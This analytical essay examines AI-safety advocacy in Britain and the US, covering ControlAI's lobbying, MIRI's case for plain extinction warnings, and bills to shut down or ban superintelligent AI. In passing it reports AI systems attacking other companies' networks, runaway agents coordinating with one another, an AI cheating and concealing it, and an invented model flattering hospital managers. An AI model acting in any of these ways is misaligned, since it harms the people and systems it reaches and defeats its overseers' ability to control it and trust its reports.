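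The sceptics might still have been right that the word "extinction" put people off. Two out of three politicians in the first group did not sign, and García Martínez does not report how many of them objected to the word. ControlAI could have tested this by giving a random half of the politicians a version that said "catastrophic harm", but nobody ran that experiment. If 60 per cent of those given the softer version had signed, the result would have supported the sceptics, although ControlAI might reasonably have preferred fewer supporters who knew about the larger danger.

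### What the numbers can support

All the figures for signatures and briefings come from ControlAI.

| Date | Briefings or meetings | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | Over 70 politicians briefed | One in three of those briefed |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | Over 100 |
| 5 May 2026 | Over 160 meetings | 125 |

The most useful outside analysis of the campaign is a 2026 EA Forum post in which lgonza and a co-author compared it with eight others. The analysis is not independent, because they belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and they let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclosed both facts. Their data on ControlAI came from its website, annual report and staff.

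They reported that about 48.5 per cent of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce at most about 78 signatures, so at least 45 or so of the 125 supporters probably signed without a briefing. If a third of the first 70 politicians signed, about 60 per cent of those ControlAI met after May 2025 did, unless some of the first group changed their minds later. The higher rate fits García Martínez's account of colleagues persuading one another, but also the simpler explanation that later invitations reached people who already sympathised.

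García Martínez herself mentioned two causes outside ControlAI's control: sexualised deepfakes had made harm from AI tangible to politicians, and people could see the technology changing around them. Other campaigners were also active. The MP who opened an AI safety debate in December 2025 thanked two people from PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of advanced AI, for helping him prepare, according to Westminster Brief's transcript.

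The signatures are still better evidence of support than polite remarks in meetings. Politicians sign the statement publicly, so outsiders can verify their support, and reporters or opponents can quote the statement back to them. García Martínez, like Wasil, distrusted politeness and looked for actions that required a busy person to give something up. But an MP gives up much less by signing a statement than by voting against the party whip.

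lgonza and the co-author considered ControlAI's recruitment at or near the fastest in their set. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers since 2020, or about 45 people a year. ControlAI's 125 in 16 months works out to about 94 a year. But 32 of the 125 sat in devolved legislatures and could not vote at Westminster. The comparison also counts from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings to that September. If the count covers only the 93 Westminster supporters and starts in September, ControlAI's rate falls to about 56 a year.

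Counting only MPs, the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, gained support faster than ControlAI. It signed up 87 MPs in about a year, compared with roughly 46 for ControlAI. But it had a wealthy Labour donor as chairman and strong public support, and Boris Johnson signed within ten days. ControlAI began with an issue few people had heard of. lgonza and the co-author wrote that the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction from AI at that time was Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives.

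They also counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with the industry and its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one, although it also briefed the prime minister's office. The count is a limited measure, because ministers have ordinary reasons to meet companies. Still, most of ControlAI's support came from people with little power over the Commons timetable.

### The amendment

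ControlAI first tried to turn support into law on 18 March 2026, when Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, tabled an amendment (NC12) to a government bill on cyber security. He had drafted it with ControlAI's help. Its eleven other sponsors were seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and an independent.

UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), proposed by Sobel, would have allowed regulations giving the secretary of state "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre, or an AI system running in one, during an emergency. The secretary of state would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things: that something had compromised an important network, that an AI system had caused or contributed to it, and that it posed a "catastrophic risk". Such a risk meant a reasonable likelihood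 of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install the equipment needed for a shutdown and hold regular exercises. Ministers would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of ordering a shutdown, and operators could have gone to the High Court.

The amendment did not use the word "extinction". It came closest in its list of subjects for a government report every six months, which included AI that could "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". It called such systems "superintelligent AI". The amendment's vocabulary was almost the same as that of American state laws, and differed from the vocabulary ControlAI had used to persuade MPs.

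ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, claimed more for the amendment than its text supports. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* reported him as saying that it would also help if the government had reason to believe somebody was developing superintelligence in Britain. But the emergency power applied only when the AI system at fault was already available to many people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not seem to cover a company still training a superintelligence in private, or an unreleased model that broke out of its developer's tests. The government could have studied these dangers in its reports.

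The government did not endorse the amendment. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among many proposals that the Commons debated together on 16 June. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that MPs voted on only three of the proposed changes. All three lost by wide margins, so a vote on NC12 would probably have failed too. The bill passed its last Commons stage without it.

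In September, peers were still calling for emergency shutdown powers, according to *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026). On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment to the same bill to help it understand AI security incidents and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reported that the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

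ControlAI had spent about two years telling parliamentarians that the government needed powers over dangerous AI. But OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and ministers would have noticed that without a campaign group. The timing fits the attack better than the March amendment.

### From regulation to a ban

García Martínez wrote that as parliamentarians came to understand the issue, ControlAI moved on to the case for prohibiting superintelligence. In December 2025 some MPs called for a ban in debates and newspaper articles, and the subject came up in two Lords debates the following month. On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in Britain under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law.

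ControlAI drafted the bill, as Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) explains. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It would require the government to monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources developers could use to build such a system.

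The definition is based on what an AI system could do to the state rather than whether it is cleverer than people. This gives officials something to test, but it does not quite match the ordinary meaning of superintelligence. A hacking system that could disable the police's and army's computers might qualify, even if it could do nothing else. Depending on how courts read "can", a system powerful enough to overthrow a government would also qualify even if it had never disobeyed anyone. The bill might therefore cover a misaligned system that was still waiting to act, which is an advantage over laws that apply only after an incident.

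Three days after Sobel introduced the bill, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support it and seek an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They described superintelligence as a "national and international security threat". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, its first full debate, for 13 November.

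In May, 93 members of the two Houses had supported a statement asking for regulation. The letter asked for much more and still drew over 70 signatures, though the two groups may not overlap completely. ControlAI could reasonably count this as progress. But a Ten Minute Rule bill that the government opposes has very little chance of becoming law, even if many peers support it.

### Canada and the United States

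ControlAI has tried the same method abroad with far fewer staff. Miotti, posting on LessWrong as Andrea (2026), reported that the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in all by March 2026. According to lgonza and the co-author, one employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in roughly nine months. Canadian parliamentary committees can summon witnesses even if the government has not agreed to a new law. Miotti credited ControlAI's work with a series of hearings on AI risk there, at which Miotti and Malo Bourgon of MIRI both testified. That claim of credit, like most of the British evidence, comes from the campaigners.

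In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, and it asks them for a global ban on developing superintelligence. lgonza and a co-author broke down an earlier total into 18 members and staff from more than 90 offices, who were met by the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee. ControlAI has also helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to elected officials. It publishes no American equivalent of the British list of supporters, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the offices it briefed agreed with what they heard.

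## MIRI's case for plain warnings, and the word superintelligence in government

ControlAI brought the word "extinction" to British politicians by quoting statements signed by scientists and company heads. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gives the warning in its own name, telling officials that if AI companies succeed in building superintelligence, everyone will die. Its staff have argued since 2024 that softened language makes governments less likely to act. In the same period, the word "superintelligence" appeared in congressional bills, a presidential directive and a summit agreement, but several of the people using it there meant something different than MIRI does.

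### "Shut it down"

In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI said it wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It still hoped that humanity would build smarter-than-human systems once somebody knew how to do so safely.

MIRI based its strategy on how legislators build coalitions, giving up a little in one place to gain a little in another. It feared that this process would weaken any law meant to prevent extinction. A partial licensing scheme may still do some good, but on MIRI's view a halt that binds only half the developers does very little, because the other half can still build the system that kills everyone. MIRI concluded that legislators would pass strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned systems would kill everyone, "including their children".

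MIRI also made a smaller request, which it called the "off-switch". Governments and companies would set up controls on computing power, and procedures for using them, so that they could stop dangerous development if they later decided to. An official can agree to this without believing that a halt will ever be necessary.

MIRI mainly addressed policymakers, their staff and the advisers they consult, especially people with experience in national security. It did not expect to persuade most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, but it wanted to keep talking to technical readers because only they could hold its arguments to a high standard.

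Several people had advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic and not to lose credibility by seeming weird. MIRI refused because it thought many other groups already took the diplomatic approach, and that their staff often agreed with MIRI in private. It thought audiences were tired of political manoeuvring and could tell when somebody was manipulating them. It also believed that only the full message could justify so large a request. MIRI accepts that, in the short term, officials may take it less seriously or stop inviting its staff.

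One reader objected that advocates risked more than being ignored, since blunt messages could also cause a backlash or make the issue partisan. A defender of the strategy replied that patiently building connections suits ordinary causes, but that AI would require several countries to act quickly on an idea most people find strange. Their disagreement depends partly on how likely and how close the catastrophe is. Somebody who expects it within a few years has less to lose by offending a committee chairman than somebody who expects decades of negotiation.

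### Shame and confidence

In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, the institute's president, argued that softened warnings fail because people are very good at picking up social cues. Listeners tend to treat the belief that AI may kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker presents it as a serious and widely shared concern. On this account, advocates who expect ridicule help to bring it about, then take it as proof that they were right to be careful.

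Soares also thought advocates could speak with more authority, because Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies had voiced the same worry. He suggested asking dismissive listeners what they knew that those people did not.

His main example was a dinner with an elected official, which he later dated to late 2024. He had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest warning they gave was that future AI might help Iranians make nuclear material. The official answered that his worries were much bigger. "I worry about recursive self-improvement and superintelligence wiping us completely off the map," he said, adding that it could start in as little as three years.

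Soares used "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, and he said this was compatible with good manners. An advocate could tell a senator that he need not agree, offer to explain the reasons, and meanwhile work with him on whatever they had in common. In the discussion under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), he gave "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death" as an example of a courageous sentence. He considered it cowardly for someone whose real worry was superintelligence to say "Well we can all agree" that terrorists should not get bioweapons, though the same sentence would be honest from a biosecurity specialist.

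By that test, people with different beliefs should say different things. One commenter, who disagreed with Soares on many points, thought the advice worked just as well for someone who believes only that the threat is real and society should do more about it. Another, who put the chance of disaster nearer 25 per cent than 90, said he could not honestly tell an official that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly designed halt might make things worse. He compared demanding a halt to the Iranian leftists' confident demands for an end to the Shah's regime, made without knowing what would follow it. Soares's advice therefore supports MIRI's message only for people who already share most of MIRI's beliefs.

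Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky published their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* later in 2025, with online answers to readers' questions. In one answer, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejected as dishonest the suggestion that advocates should talk instead about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. He said listeners would notice, because an argument that the speaker considers secondary tends not to quite make sense, for the same reasons that the speaker considers it secondary. He also said that this approach was unnecessary, because frank conversations in Washington had often gone well, and that there might be no time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence.

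His remaining argument is that measures against one danger often do little about another. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make an AI-assisted bioweapon harder to build, but it would not slow a company training a superintelligence. Akash Wasil's later experience supports this argument, since he found that officials who heard only about security tended to conclude that America should build faster.

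Soares's position in 2025 was also stronger than MIRI's in 2024. The strategy had said that blunt communication was lacking and that MIRI was well placed to provide it while other groups compromised. In the essay, Soares called those groups' communication "useless at best" and probably harmful so far, citing SB 1047. If everyone took his advice, nobody would do the coalition work that the strategy had assigned to other groups.

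### Seven readers and one dinner

Soares was more open than most advocates about how he gathered his evidence. He and Yudkowsky had sent advance copies of the book to people they hoped would endorse it. Famous strangers such as Barack Obama and Oprah Winfrey mostly did not reply. Most people who work in AI declined to comment, and so did most elected officials, though some of the officials praised the book privately. He recalled approaching seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time.

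Five out of seven is a high rate, and few advocates report how many people turned them down. But MIRI chose the seven, and a retired official who praises a book does not have to vote on anything. Soares wrote that none of the members of Congress who had privately praised the book would endorse it in public. Wasil had also found congressional staff sympathetic in private but inactive in public.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, made the qualified statement. He was sceptical that AI would lead to extinction, but conceded that this "may reflect a failure of imagination on my part", and he thought the book's proposals deserved serious consideration. His response shows that a blunt argument can win some support for action from a reader who doubts its conclusion.

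The dinner is weak evidence that a speaker's confidence spreads to listeners, because the official already feared superintelligence when he sat down. It does show that the other guests had misjudged him. One commenter told Soares that the story was about which beliefs go over well with officials, not about how to express them. Soares said that he was not free to share the details of such dinners, and that people sometimes told him politicians were only repeating what their supporters wanted to hear.

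Soares also tended to find ambiguous remarks encouraging. In a somewhat dismissive podcast conversation in January 2025, Senator Ted Cruz asked Elon Musk how real the prospect of "killer robots annihilating humanity" was. Later that year, an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and worried that China would continue. Some of Soares's friends thought both exchanges were bad signs, but Soares thought they were good ones because the politicians were at least considering the real danger. If dismissive and serious remarks both count as progress, it is hard to say what would count as failure. Soares did admit that the fate of SB 1047 fitted his friends' view as well as his own. One of those friends, who had helped write the bill, added that even if courage worked in 2025, that would not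 show it would have worked in 2023.

The sharpest criticism in the discussion was about tone. A commenter agreed that advocates should not seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to present a belief as obvious to someone who has never considered it. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are idiots, or is an ideologue unaware of how many people disagree. They also lose the chance to say, "Actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" The commenter preferred to warn people which claims were harder to accept. He found it easier to persuade them that AI is a huge deal than that an AI "might want to take our stuff".

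Soares replied that he did not want anybody to fake certainty. He complained that people who argue over whether the danger is 25 or 90 per cent carry that hesitation into meetings and forget to mention that they all think the race is reckless. The two positions are fairly close, since an advocate can say plainly that he expects a catastrophe and still treat the listener's doubts as reasonable, much as Leticia García Martínez did in her briefings for ControlAI.

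MIRI's predicted loss of access is difficult to measure, because people seldom disclose whom they decided not to invite. MIRI has still taken part in official meetings. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, attended Chuck Schumer's forum in 2023 and later testified in Canada. But Jason Green-Lowe's congressional meetings ended quickly when he proposed a ban or pause on superintelligence research. Staff may accept a frightening description of the problem without supporting the proposed remedy.

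The public may react differently from officials. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a research group, ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Of the AI harms tested, human extinction did the least to make people willing to act, scoring 14 on an index where environmental harm scored 100. The trial did not include legislators or their staff, who are MIRI's main audience.

### A question in the House

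On 16 April 2026, a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) reports that members brought up pornographic deepfakes, data centres' energy use and chatbots that handle government data. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, then asked whether anyone on the panel believed that in the AI race "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction".

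Robert Atkinson, the founder of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us." He added that the government should seriously fund research on AI safety. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, the former Pentagon official who had once complained about self-promoting effective altruists, warned that America could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security concerns.

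The exchange resembles the one at Soares's dinner, but here the speakers are named. Crane, the legislator, raised the subject of destruction himself, while Beall, the advocate, talked about competitiveness. The account includes only one sentence from Beall, so he may well have said more.

Nobody in the published account uses the word "superintelligence". Crane asked about the AI race in general, and many members worried about one existing model, Mythos. Anthropic had limited it to selected customers because it appeared able to break into banks and government agencies.

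### What Sanders would ban

Independent Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont did use the word "superintelligence". On 3 September 2026, he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department wrote safety rules. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, and noted that OpenAI had released its Astra model the same day.

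The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, does not contain the word "extinction". Sanders spoke of systems that "humanity cannot fully control" and of "Big Tech oligarchs". He listed the summer's incidents, quoting messages that OpenAI's runaway agents had sent one another, such as "We should obey collective". He also quoted Meta's promise to "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, along with similar commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, so he could present the ban as holding the companies to their word. ControlAI had used the 2023 extinction statement in much the same way.

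Some AI company employees were blunter than the senator. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, also endorsed the bill.

The summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* by its sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This second part resembles the definition in ControlAI's British bill.

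The summary's word "match" matters because a system that matches people across a broad range of tasks is close to what most researchers call AGI, which several companies openly want to build, and is well short of superintelligence as Nick Bostrom and MIRI use the term. But The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026) described the definition in the introduced bill as AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields, and Cappelletti wrote "exceeds". A court would use the text of the bill, but a staffer who read only the summary would think her member was banning considerably more than the bill does.

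The pause is easier to apply because it relies on a number. According to The Standard, it would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold that the new department's secretary would adjust each year. Bittern, the invented model from earlier, would be well above that threshold. Marlowe Systems could apparently keep selling it, since the ban on deployment applies to unreleased systems, but could not modify it. To retrain Bittern to stop flattering hospital managers, Marlowe would have to wait until the department was fully staffed and had published its rules.

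Anyone who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compared to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 model bill had similar penalties but no sponsor in Congress. Sanders introduced his bill on 23 September, and Casar introduced a House version the next day. Neither bill had much chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

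The bill partly supports the reader who feared that plain warnings would polarise the issue. Its best-known backers are on the left, and in November Representative Yassamin Ansari urged putting the ban at the "top of the Democratic agenda on day 1". Republicans who shared Crane's worry would have found it hard to support a ban presented that way. In December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that he planned to revive the bill when the new Congress met in January, and noted that regulators would still have to decide when improvements across many abilities add up to superintelligence.

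### "Super Intelligence" at the White House

President Trump made this question moot in September 2026 by using the word as a new name for AI. He first asked his followers on social media whether "Superior", "Extreme" or "Supreme" Intelligence would be a better name. He then told the United Nations General Assembly that the American government would call the technology "Super Intelligence" because the word "artificial" makes it "sound fake", as quoted in Comic Sands' *Trump Dragged After Offering Mind-Numbing Name Change For AI*.

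He then directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and "AI" with "SI", wherever the law allows it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The stated reason was that the new term better captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". Used this way, "superintelligence" covers everything officials used to call AI, including spam filters.

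The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House that month uses the term in the same way, because it covers existing frontier models. The companies did not have to accept that AI might one day far exceed human ability, or say what should happen if it did.

The table applies four uses of the word to three kinds of system.

| Who uses the word | A chatbot that often makes mistakes | A model as good as a competent professional at most desk work | A model far better than people at nearly everything |
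|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and MIRI | No | No | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar's summary | No | Probably | Yes |
| The House bill, as The Standard describes it | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Trump's directive | Yes | Yes | Yes |

MIRI had spent years trying to get officials to say "superintelligence," but after September 2026 an official's use of the word was no longer evidence that they had understood the warning. An official who promises to lead the world in superintelligence may only mean that he supports American software, and a constituent who hears a legislator say she wants to "ban superintelligence" may now think she wants to ban all AI.

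### One dialogue, two names

The same confusion appeared in diplomacy within days. After Trump met Xi Jinping at the White House in late September, the two governments announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both announcements. The White House named the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council confirmed a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to AI". The two texts are otherwise almost identical. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the two leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but the official Chinese text does not support this.

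The difference in names did no obvious harm, because both governments were talking about the same thing. A channel for "SI incidents" would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face attack in the White House's sense of the word, but in MIRI's sense no incident would qualify until it was too late to report.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, explaining the purpose of the talks on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described loss of control in plain language and did not claim that machines would outthink people. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month, they agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. They did not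 put that agreement in any written statement, and the public knows of it only because Bessent told a television interviewer.

VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* shows how the renaming can make a news story confusing. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, uses "SI" for military AI and quotes Trump as proud that America leads the world in superintelligence. The article also reports Ansari's demand to ban artificial superintelligence, and an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that humanity could keep control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter" than people. Readers have to work out that Trump and Ansari meant different things.

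### Where the change came from

Advocates had very little to do with the White House's choice of word. Trump complained that "artificial" sounds fake, and the three names in his poll suggest that he wanted to praise the technology rather than warn about it. Companies may have made the word more familiar. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* described technology executives sending Washington rival "blueprints for superintelligence" in the summer of 2026, including Mark Zuckerberg's case for "personal superintelligence" that everybody could use. A politician who learned the word from him would take it as a product name. Zuckerberg saw a danger in a few companies and governments controlling the technology, and his safeguard was to give it to everyone.

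Companies also used the advocates' language when the law encouraged candour. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic had listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its share offering. Investors can sue a company for leaving a risk out of its prospectus, so its lawyers have a reason to be more direct than its lobbyists.

In March 2026, before the summer's attacks, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) drafted a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. Its findings quoted a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. Sanders therefore got both the idea of a prohibition and the word "superintelligence" from scientists who had spoken publicly. He did not ask Congress to enact that prohibition until September,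 when his announcement dwelt on the attacks. He seems to have adopted the demand because scientists had stated it directly, and the attacks seem to have prompted him to put it to Congress.

When Crane asked his question in April, the public did not yet know about any of those attacks, and members were discussing the news about Mythos. This fits the view of a commenter who told Soares that officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares answered that staffers were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023, and that his dinner took place before the models that shocked Washington in early 2025. He thought stories of an AI cheating and hiding it had done as much as any gain in ability to make officials receptive, and that blunt advocates had brought many of those stories to Congress. Wasil's 2023 meetings partly support Soares's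 account, since few staff were scornful. But Wasil found only a handful of committed allies, and many more members were working on bills in September 2026.

None of this isolates the effect of MIRI's work. Several groups were briefing Congress, some bluntly and some carefully, and nobody has compared the offices each group visited.

The clearest case of a plain warning moving legislators came from a company insider, Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the race to build self-improving models might end in human extinction. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026), citing Semafor's unnamed sources, reported that his resignation was the main motive for a bipartisan safety bill that Amy Klobuchar, John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating. Cruz had been asking Musk about killer robots twenty months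 earlier. Coxon had given up his job to speak, which few advocates can match, and he did so weeks after the public learned that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. Klobuchar herself said the bill would offer "commonsense guardrails to address the risks posed by AI systems".
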